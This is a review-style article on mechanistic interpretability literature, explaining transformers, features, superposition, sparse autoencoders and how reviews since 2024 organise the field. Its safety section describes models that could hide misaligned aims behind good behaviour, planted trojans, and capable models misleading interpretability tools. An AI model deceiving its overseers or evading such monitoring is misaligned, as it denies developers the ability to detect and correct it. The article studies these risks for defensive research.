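# Surveys, Primers and Open-Problem Papers in Mechanistic Interpretability

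## Background: model internals and the reviews before 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts and computations. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not write the resulting computation, and nobody can simply read it off the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

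Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly after 2020, and its results were scattered across blog posts, online articles and conference papers. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried to organize these results in seven reviews. To follow those reviews, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model works and what a few terms mean.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of the models in the reviews are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. The usual variant, the decoder-only transformer, takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Given "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", a good model assigns "Mary" a high probability. To generate text, software picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again.

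A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and a token's row becomes the starting vector at that token's position. To represent word order, older designs add a position vector at this stage, while modern ones typically add position information later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

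Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

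A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, and these weights sum to 1. It then transforms the vectors at those positions, combines them according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the example, a head at the final "to" might give most of its weight to "Mary" and copy information about that name forward. One pair of matrices determines the weights and another pair determines what the head copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

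The other part, the feedforward layer (often written "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) passes on a helpful description of each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached; the stronger the match, the more of that vector the neuron adds to the stream.

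The output layer, or unembedding matrix, converts the last layer's vector at the last position into one score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers between the embedding and the output layer.

What do all those layers contribute? Elhage and colleagues answer by taking them away. A transformer with no layers goes straight from embedding to unembedding, so its prediction can depend only on the current token. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which: "Obama" after "Barack", for instance. To use anything earlier in the text, a model needs attention heads, because no other component carries information from one position to another. (This account leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that keeps training stable. Most interpretability papers leave it out of their equations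 too.)

### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes while it processes an input, such as the value of one neuron, the output of one head, or the residual stream at a middle layer. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. Ferrando and colleagues use "representation" as a synonym for "activation". Because the network is software, a researcher can stop it partway, overwrite an activation and let it continue. In the simplest experiment of this sort, the researcher sets a neuron to zero and checks whether the output changes.

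A feature is, roughly, a unit of information that a network represents internally, but there is no agreed definition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours studying neurons in image-recognition networks, chiefly InceptionV1, and found considerable evidence that individual neurons can each stand for one thing. Some neurons responded to curves, each at a different orientation, and together they covered the full circle. Others responded to dog heads at any angle. But one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which are apparently unrelated. They called such neurons polysemantic and suspected superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They therefore defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as a special case.

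Other writers define features differently. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, treats a feature as a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower", and admits that the idea is fuzzy. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

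The wording of a definition affects what counts as a feature. For example, a faint pattern in an image may be invisible to humans but reliably change a classifier's answer. Bereska and Gavves want a definition that includes such patterns, since they expect capable models to use features with no human counterpart. Nanda is unsure whether such a pattern counts as interpretable. Because of its causal clause, the definition of Barez and colleagues excludes information that a researcher can detect in the activations but that the model never uses. The other definitions could include it.

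A circuit is part of a network's computation graph that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Zoom In*, the nodes of the graph are features and the edges are the weights between them. For example, a car detector takes input from detectors for wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues supported their account of curve detectors with a reconstruction as well as pictures. They worked out a curve-detection algorithm from the weights, set new weights by hand to implement it, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

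In language models, the nodes of a circuit are often whole attention heads or feedforward layers. In a standard small example, two heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. At each position, the first passes along the identity of the preceding token. The second, the induction head, uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish two easily confused uses of the word "circuit". Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability over a whole dataset, while others trace how the model reached its output on one particular input. In either case, the network may also produce the behaviour through other routes, and it is hard to tell from the circuit alone whether it does.

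### Surveys and introductions before 2024

Researchers were studying the internals of language models well before most of them used the word "mechanistic", and by 2020 there was enough work to survey. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) covered more than 150 studies of one model, BERT, a transformer from Google that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Most of the studies gave BERT sentences with gaps to fill, examined its attention weights, or trained probes, which are small classifiers meant to predict a chosen property, such as part of speech, from the model's activations.

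Probes recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's activations. Yet in one study BERT's predictions stayed the same when the experimenter shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. In another, replacing the names in a test of which expressions refer to the same person changed 85% of the predictions. Either BERT's grammar was incomplete or its tasks did not require it. Rogers and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, partly because extra training on parsing made little difference to performance on other tasks.

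Their discussion of probing quotes a warning from one of the papers under review that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". A more powerful probe does not help, because it may learn the property itself when the model has not. A few groups had begun to try an alternative, deleting the information from the activations and measuring what the model then did worse. This is a causal experiment of the kind that later reviews treat as central.

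*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is a broader survey, covering more than 300 works on both image and language models. It sorts methods by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks, or the representations spread across a layer. It also separates methods applied during training to make a network easier to interpret from methods that analyse the network afterwards. The survey treats circuits as one topic under subnetworks, alongside sparsity and modularity. It calls polysemantic neurons a "hazard" because explanations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

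They called the field "largely unproductive" and asked for benchmarks and for tools that engineers could use to diagnose and fix models. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still objected that existing reviews mostly treat the subject as an observational science, and Barez and colleagues called the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

Conference tutorials developed in a similar way. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet et al., 2024), a tutorial at a computational linguistics conference in March 2024, named only two comparable predecessors in its series, from 2020 and 2021. Both had taught general techniques that work on any architecture. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* argued that such techniques often give conflicting results on transformers, and spent part of its time on residual streams and circuits. Its reading list included four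 general surveys of interpretability, but none specifically on mechanistic interpretability.

Newcomers to that subject had to learn it from other sources. *Zoom In*, published in Distill, an online journal of interactive articles, made three claims that it called speculative: that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models (universality). It compared these to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. The framework of Elhage and colleagues appeared on a website of Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. Neel Nanda, one of its authors, later wrote introductions independently. When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed Nanda that February, the host said that Nanda's current work included producing resources to help build the field.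 The glossary is the most ambitious of these texts, which later reviews could build on. It explains terms and also assesses the ideas behind them, saying, for example, that the strongest form of the universality claim is probably false.

### Research debt and the reviews since 2024

Bereska and Gavves list seven such introductions, by Olah, Nanda, Lee Sharkey and their co-authors, and describe them as scattered "in a blog or list format". They say they wrote a full review to address research debt, a term from Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) for the explanatory work that a field has left undone.

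Part of their argument is that if an author spends effort *a* explaining an idea and each of *N* readers spends effort *b* understanding it, the total effort is *a* + *bN*. A hurried explanation saves a little of *a* once but raises *b* for every reader. With 100,000 readers, one second saved per reader adds up to roughly 30 hours. Researchers in a community read each other's work, so as the community grows, keeping up takes more effort, until people retreat into specialities and the field fragments. The remedy, which they call distillation, involves more than polishing prose, because a good explanation often changes the idea itself through better notation or a better abstraction.

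Mechanistic interpretability fits this description fairly well. In 2023, a reader could find "feature" defined as a direction in one standard introduction and as a property of the input in another. It is less clear that a review is the right remedy. Olah and Carter doubted that one person writing a textbook could clear the debt, because that person's energy would be spread too thin to rework every idea from scratch. Several teams still wrote reviews at nearly the same time. Bereska and Gavves cite the primer by Ferrando and colleagues and a practical review by Daking Rai and co-authors as concurrent work, and Aaron Mueller and co-authors followed in August 2024 with a survey of causal methods.

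In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions set out what remained unsolved. The two reviews of 2026 are a guide by Zhang and colleagues, which covers over 200 papers, and a much longer survey by Barez and colleagues. The survey's opening chart still uses different colours for formally published work and work without peer review.

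| Review | Date and place of publication | Length | Intended reader | Organising idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024, preprint | About 200,000 characters with references | AI researchers and practitioners new to the field | Concepts, then methods, then relevance to AI safety |
| Ferrando and colleagues | April 2024, preprint | About 270,000 characters | Technical readers in language processing | Locating the parts behind a prediction; decoding the information in activations |
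| Rai and co-authors | July 2024, preprint | – | Beginners | The research task at hand |
| Mueller and co-authors | August 2024, preprint | – | Researchers choosing which internal parts to study | Causal mediators: the parts through which an input affects the output |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025, preprint; September 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | – | Researchers choosing what to work on | Unsolved problems |
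| Zhang and colleagues | January 2026, preprint; revised April 2026 | 52 pages before the appendix | Researchers who want to improve models | Locate, steer, improve |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026, preprint; covers methods up to mid-2026 | 182 pages, with the conclusion at page 127 | Researchers choosing and combining methods for safety | Whether understanding a model makes it safer |

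## Bereska and Gavves's review for AI safety (April 2024)

Bereska and Gavves, of the University of Amsterdam, called mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on its basic terms. They therefore put four definitions and six hypotheses in numbered boxes, which makes it easier to dispute one claim at a time. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review later that year, and the revised text covers several papers from after April.

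### Four definitions

Under Definition 1, a feature is a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. The test behind it comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). A candidate feature that takes up several dimensions counts as two features if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be, or that are never active together, as with different breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Bereska and Gavves extend the idea from patterns in the input to abstract concepts inside the model, but they give no test for the wider version.

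Definition 2 instead defines a feature as anything that would ideally have its own neuron in a network with neurons to spare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) preferred a similar definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, after considering two others. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad because it would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also thought it too narrow to count only what humans understand, since a protein-folding model might learn a chemical structure still unknown to chemists. They admitted that their preferred definition was slightly circular. It is also hard to apply because nobody can train the hypothetical larger network to check which features get their own neurons.

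Bereska and Gavves do not reconcile the two definitions, which can yield different numbers of features. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the seven days of the week in a circle. That circle can be a single two-dimensional feature under Definition 1. However, a larger network might well give each day its own neuron, which would make seven features under Definition 2.

Definition 3 defines a circuit as *Zoom In* does, with features as nodes and weights as edges. Definition 4 introduces the motif, a pattern of features or circuits that recurs across models and tasks, such as curve detectors in image models and induction heads in language models. The evidence for circuits does not fully meet Definition 3. In one of the review's main examples, the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, the nodes are attention heads, which may each handle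 many features. The review also acknowledges that full circuit analysis had worked only in small models trained on tasks such as addition. In large models, researchers had explained narrow behaviours.

### Superposition, worked through by hand

Hypothesis 1, superposition, holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. The review lists this as one of three possible reasons why a neuron might respond to unrelated things. Under superposition, this happens because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Another possibility is that there is enough room, but the features lie along directions that do not line up with the neurons. A third is that noise during training, such as from randomly switching neurons off, may encourage the network to spread one feature over several neurons. Superposition is possible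 because, although only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

The main evidence is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its input *x* lists the strengths of several features. Each strength is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to recover it:

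h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying *h* by Wᵀ gives each feature a score for how far *h* points along its direction. The bias *b* raises or lowers each score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Training reduces the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

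The pentagon is simple enough to check by hand. Its five unit vectors are 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.31. An active feature adds 1 to its own score, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to each neighbour's score, and −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) to each of the other two.

| Features switched on, at strength 1 | x′₁ | x′₂ | x′₃ | x′₄ | x′₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
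| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its score is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours score 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two score −1.12, which ReLU turns into zero. The feature comes back weaker, but there are no false positives. A trained network can restore a lone feature to full strength by lengthening the vectors, for example to a squared length of 1.45 with a bias of −0.45. Without the bias and ReLU, the output would be 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which is mostly interference. Elhage and colleagues show that, because of this interference, a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too.

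The network also recovers two neighbours correctly, because each adds 0.31 to the other's score and the bias subtracts it. It fails with two non-neighbours. Each scores 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and is lost, while the feature between them scores 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network therefore misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent. No decoder could fix this, because the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the vector for feature 2, so the same *h* could have come from feature 2 alone.

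The pentagon is therefore a good choice when features are sparse. If each feature is active 10% of the time, exactly one feature is active in about 33% of inputs, and only a non-neighbouring pair is active in fewer than 4%. If each feature is active 50% of the time, the two cases are equally common, at about 16% each, and the pentagon is a poor choice.

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy model that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bereska and Gavves are less careful in their box on the toy model, where they describe superposition as already observed in networks trained on real data. Their evidence from language models is more limited than that suggests. They cite a probing study in which early layers appeared to use combinations of neurons for many features, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some higher-level features. Near the end of the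 review, they list superposition among the assumptions that still need testing, because redundancy can also produce polysemantic neurons.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions for superposition as far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same two equations to study when a network stores all its features and when it drops some. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, citing a result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

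### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo it

If superposition is right, then reading a network means reversing the compression without knowing *W*. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train for this purpose on a finished model's activations. Bereska and Gavves give it as follows, where *x* is now an activation from inside the model and *h* is a longer list of numbers, called latents:

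h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h = Σ hᵢfᵢ

L = |x − x′|² + α|h|₁

The first line, the encoder, has the same form as the second half of the toy model. It compares the activation with one weight vector per latent, applies a threshold through the bias, and sets negative results to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary vectors fᵢ, each multiplied by its latent's value. Ideally each fᵢ is the direction of one feature.

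The last line is the loss that training reduces. Its first term is the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstructed one. With this term alone, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents for every activation, and none of them would need to have a clear meaning. The second term therefore adds up the latents' values and multiplies the sum by α, which pushes most of the values to zero. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count does not change smoothly, so the usual training methods cannot reduce it. A larger α gives sparser descriptions and less accurate reconstructions.

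The penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be. Suppose one dictionary vector of length 1 matches the activation perfectly. The loss is then (1 − h)² + αh, which is smallest at h = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 when it should be 1. Bereska and Gavves call this shrinkage, and describe a variant that reduces it by computing which latents are active separately from how strong they are.

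The pentagon reveals a more basic limitation. Even with the correct five directions, an autoencoder can identify the wrong features when its assumption of sparsity fails. If features 1 and 3 are active together, it can describe the activation as one unit of each, at a penalty of 2α, or as 0.62 units of feature 2, at a penalty of 0.62α. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the penalty differs, and the loss favours the second description, which is wrong.

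Bereska and Gavves are optimistic about SAEs overall. They report that SAE latents score better than neurons on automated interpretability tests, and that researchers had already scaled SAEs to leading models. But checking an SAE's dictionary is difficult because nobody knows a language model's true features. One workaround is to use models trained on chess or Othello transcripts, where the board state provides features that researchers know in advance.

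### Linear representation: Othello boards and weekdays

Hypothesis 2 is that features are directions in activation space. One argument for it is that most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to read. Much experimental evidence also supports the hypothesis. In older word-embedding models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear probes find many concepts in language models, and adding a vector to the activations can change a model's sentiment or its tendency to refuse requests.

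The review's first difficult case is Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the model's activations. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes had error rates above 20%, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7% in the deeper layers. The model therefore appeared to store the board nonlinearly.

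In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and co-authors then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and found that linear probes worked well. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe cannot make that switch. Nanda and co-authors could also control the model's play by adding vectors along the new directions.

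*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-test, supports them. It reports that a linear probe on the original model gets 74.5% of squares right with the black/white labels and 98.6% with the relative ones. The black/white probe does worse than the paper's baseline, which guesses the board from where the discs were placed and ignores all flips, so its 74.5% is no evidence that the model tracks the game.

The linear hypothesis survived this dispute, which also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have picked the wrong labels. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what you count as the features. "Black" in Othello fits well with Bereska and Gavves's suggestion that, if the hypothesis holds, a concept that only a complex probe can find is not explicitly represented, and the probe computes it from other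 features in the model.

The second difficult case is the circular representation of the days of the week. Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary vectors from SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found groups in which the days and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. A position on such a circle needs two coordinates, so a single direction is not enough to represent it.

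To test whether models use these circles, they gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

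Bereska and Gavves call this a "clear and convincing existence proof" of nonlinear representations, and say the experiments confirmed that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Given today's evidence, I would state both claims more weakly.

Whether the circles count as nonlinear depends partly on wording. Engels and colleagues now describe them as linear because each lies within a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

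*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) raises a bigger problem for the claim about computation. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model's representations of the months do form a circle at the word "August". But the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary addition, and later layers convert 14 into February. No circle of answers is detectable where the addition happens. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from an addition prompt into a months question, the model turned the sum into the matching month about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The earlier experiment changed which day or month went into the calculation, so it provides little evidence of how the model carries the calculation out.

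The circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the gaps between days represent times of day. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states that happen to sit in a ring.

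The strict form of Hypothesis 2 still fails because the model's layout of the days needs two dimensions. But the case that models calculate by moving around the circle has weakened.

### Universality, simulation and simulated agents

Hypotheses 3 and 4 are a weak and a strong version of the universality claim in *Zoom In*. The weak version is that models converge on analogous solutions with common underlying principles, although the particular features and circuits may depend on details such as the random seed. The strong version is that the same core features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways on similar tasks and data. If the strong version were true, a researcher could explain a mechanism in one model and expect to find it in others trained similarly.

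Recurring motifs such as curve detectors support at least the weak version, and Bereska and Gavves compare them to similar neural structures in different animal species. The main evidence against the strong version comes from small networks trained on group composition, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. These networks used the same families of circuits, but which exact circuits they developed, and in what order, seemed arbitrary. Bereska and Gavves therefore favor the weak version.

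Hypotheses 5 and 6 are more speculative, and both come from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous author janus. The simulation hypothesis is that a model trained to predict text will, if optimized strongly enough, simulate the causal processes that produced the text. The review contrasts this with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which learn correlations from text but cannot form causal models because they never intervene in the world. It cites evidence for the hypothesis from models that track chess and Othello boards, represent places and dates, or encode the layout of mazes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

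These results show that prediction can lead a model to represent what it is predicting. But an Othello board, with 64 squares and fixed rules, is much simpler than the processes behind human writing, which include people's beliefs and intentions. The condition "with strong enough optimization" also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a defender can answer most negative results by saying that the model needed more training.

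Prediction orthogonality is the hypothesis that a predictive model can simulate agents pursuing any objective with any degree of skill. The review offers no experimental evidence for it. The hypothesis matters to the safety argument because, if it is true, a model with no goals of its own could still behave like an agent with dangerous goals.

The survey by Barez and colleagues also has a chapter on core hypotheses, so it gives some idea of which of the review's hypotheses lasted. It keeps superposition, linear representation and universality, which researchers use to decide how to take a network apart. It also keeps the distinction between weak and strong universality, and makes a similar one for linear representation, where the strong version covers all concepts and the weak version only some. The evidence favours the weak version. The survey omits simulation and prediction orthogonality,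 and its fourth hypothesis is privileged access, the idea that a language model can report things about its own computation that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

### The four-way taxonomy of methods

The review classifies methods by four properties. Causal nature is whether a method only observes activations or also changes them to see the effect. Phase is whether researchers apply the method to a trained model ("post-hoc") or build interpretability in before or during training. Locality is the method's scope, from a single neuron to the whole model. Comprehensiveness is whether the method aims at a full or partial explanation.

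| Method | Causal nature | Phase | Locality | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization: generate an input that strongly activates a neuron | Observation | Post-hoc | Local | Partial |
| Exemplars: find real inputs that do so | Observation | Post-hoc | Local | Partial |
| Probes | Observation | Post-hoc | Both | Both |
| Logit lens: apply the output layer to an intermediate activation | Observation | Post-hoc | Global | Partial |
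| Sparse autoencoders | Observation | Post-hoc | Both | Comprehensive |
| Activation patching: replace an activation with one from another run | Intervention | Post-hoc | Local | Partial |
| Path patching: do the same along chosen connections | Intervention | Post-hoc | Both | Both |
| Causal abstraction: test whether the network matches a simpler causal model | Intervention | Post-hoc | Global | Comprehensive |
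| Hypothesis testing: swap activations that an explanation treats as equivalent | Intervention | Post-hoc | Global | Comprehensive |
| Intrinsic methods: train the network to be easier to interpret | – | Before or during training | Global | Comprehensive |

The first column is the most useful because, as with BERT, finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. Bereska and Gavves therefore recommend combining the two kinds of method, for example by finding features with an SAE and then patching them to test their effects.

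The other columns distinguish the methods less, because nearly every method is post-hoc and several entries are "both". "Comprehensive" describes what a method aims to do more than what it achieves, which is why SAEs get the label despite the problems above. Bereska and Gavves do say that the table records general tendencies.

The one row on training reflects how little success researchers had achieved there. In one attempt, a different activation function increased the number of neurons with a single clear meaning but made the remaining neurons harder to interpret. The review suggests that training networks free of superposition may be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power.

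### The case for safety and the list of harms

Bereska and Gavves argue for interpretability largely because models might be deceptive. A model that behaves well to hide its aims will pass behavioural tests, so developers need to examine its internals. They suggest that developers could design a model to be interpretable before they train it, watch for early signs of misaligned goals during training, and check the finished model for dishonesty.

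They also expect some less direct benefits. Interpretability might reveal a new capability before it shows up in behaviour, or turn a theoretical risk into a concrete example that persuades companies to be more careful. It might let developers find and erase private or dangerous information. The most ambitious proposals are to extract a model's knowledge without letting it act, and to find its internal representation of human values and redirect its internal search process towards those values. The review cites only arguments for these two proposals, not working demonstrations.

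The central claim about deception was hard to test in 2024 because there was little evidence of models becoming deceptive on their own. The review proposes practising on trojans, hidden behaviours that researchers plant by tampering with the training data, but acknowledges that they are an imperfect substitute. A trojan usually changes the model's behaviour as soon as it is triggered, whereas deception could develop gradually and stay internal for a long time. Even perfect interpretability tools would do little about risks from the wider economy or from interactions between many AI systems.

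The first harm on the review's list is faster progress in AI capabilities. Bereska and Gavves think interpretability had historically made little difference to that progress, but they name exceptions, including new architectures inspired by induction heads and efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens. Their other example, scaling laws, is less convincing, because researchers find those by measuring how a model's error changes with its size and data, which does not require looking inside the model. They also worry that automated interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves, which is in tension with their argument elsewhere that interpretability must be automated to work on large models.

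The second harm is dual use. A technique that removes dangerous knowledge from a model could also remove politically inconvenient knowledge, and a tool that finds a model's weaknesses could help attackers as easily as defenders.

The third is false confidence, where people trust a system because they overestimate how well they understand it. A well-known probing method, which the review discusses elsewhere, could cause this. It looks for what a model believes to be true by finding a direction that gives consistent answers for a statement and its negation, but later work showed that arbitrary features can pass this test equally well. A developer who relied on it could think they were monitoring honesty while measuring something unrelated. Bereska and Gavves add that researchers tend to publish their most convincing examples and to work on small, convenient models, and that a capable model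 might learn to mislead the tools.

The review repeats other researchers' advice to publish selectively and focus on lower-risk areas to avoid speeding up AI capabilities. It calls for better evaluation and benchmarks to guard against false confidence, but offers no remedy for dual use. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists false confidence first among the risks and, unlike the review, doesn't give faster capabilities its own heading.

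## Ferrando and co-authors' primer on transformers (April 2024)

Ferrando and colleagues, from universities in Barcelona and Groningen and from Meta's AI lab, concentrate on how the methods work, whereas Bereska and Gavves wrote with AI safety in mind. The primer starts with the equations of the decoder-only transformer and uses the same notation for nearly every method.

The primer makes it easier to see when different groups have used one method under several names. For example, the terms "causal mediation analysis", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" come from different papers, but the primer describes them all as activation patching, which replaces a component's output during a run and measures the change in the prediction.

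The primer divides methods into localization, which tries to identify the input tokens or model components that caused a prediction, and decoding, which tries to identify the information an activation contains. For example, if a model must determine which noun a pronoun refers to in a language with grammatical gender, localization might pick out a few attention heads, and decoding might show whether the activations those heads read contain the noun's gender. Researchers usually need both, since finding the important heads does not explain what they do, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

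### The output scores as a sum

Most of the localization methods rest on one identity, which follows from the way the residual stream accumulates. At the last position, the final vector is the embedding, x⁰, plus the outputs of all the attention heads and feedforward blocks. The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix W_U to get its output scores, or logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards, so

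logits = x⁰W_U + Σ (head output)W_U + Σ (feedforward output)W_U

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its logits are therefore a sum of 157 terms: 144 from heads, 12 from feedforward blocks and one from the embedding.

The identity needs one approximation in practice. Before the unembedding, the model applies layer normalization, which divides the vector by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the components together, so researchers usually treat it as a constant. The identity also describes only the last step of the computation. Each head's output is a separate term, but it depends on what earlier components added to the residual stream.

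### What a head reads and what it writes

The background section mentioned that one pair of matrices determines where a head attends and another pair determines what it copies. Multiplying each pair together gives two matrices, W_QK and W_OV. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*, the head's attention weights and output there are

aᵢ = softmax(xᵢ W_QK Xᵀ / √d_k)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

where *X* stacks the vectors at position *i* and all earlier positions, and d_k is the head's internal width. W_QK (query–key) takes two vectors and returns one number, which measures how well the current position matches an earlier one. W_OV (output–value) takes the vector at the earlier position and returns the vector that the head will add at the current one. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768, but each is the product of two thin matrices of width 64. A head can therefore read from and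 write to only a small part of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues, who introduced this way of writing attention in their 2021 framework, used it to predict an error in one-layer models without feedforward blocks. A head's effect in these models depends on three tokens: the earlier token it attends to, the current token, and the possible next token. W_QK relates the earlier token to the current one, and W_OV relates the earlier token to the possible next one, but no part of the head relates all three. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in their models' weights.

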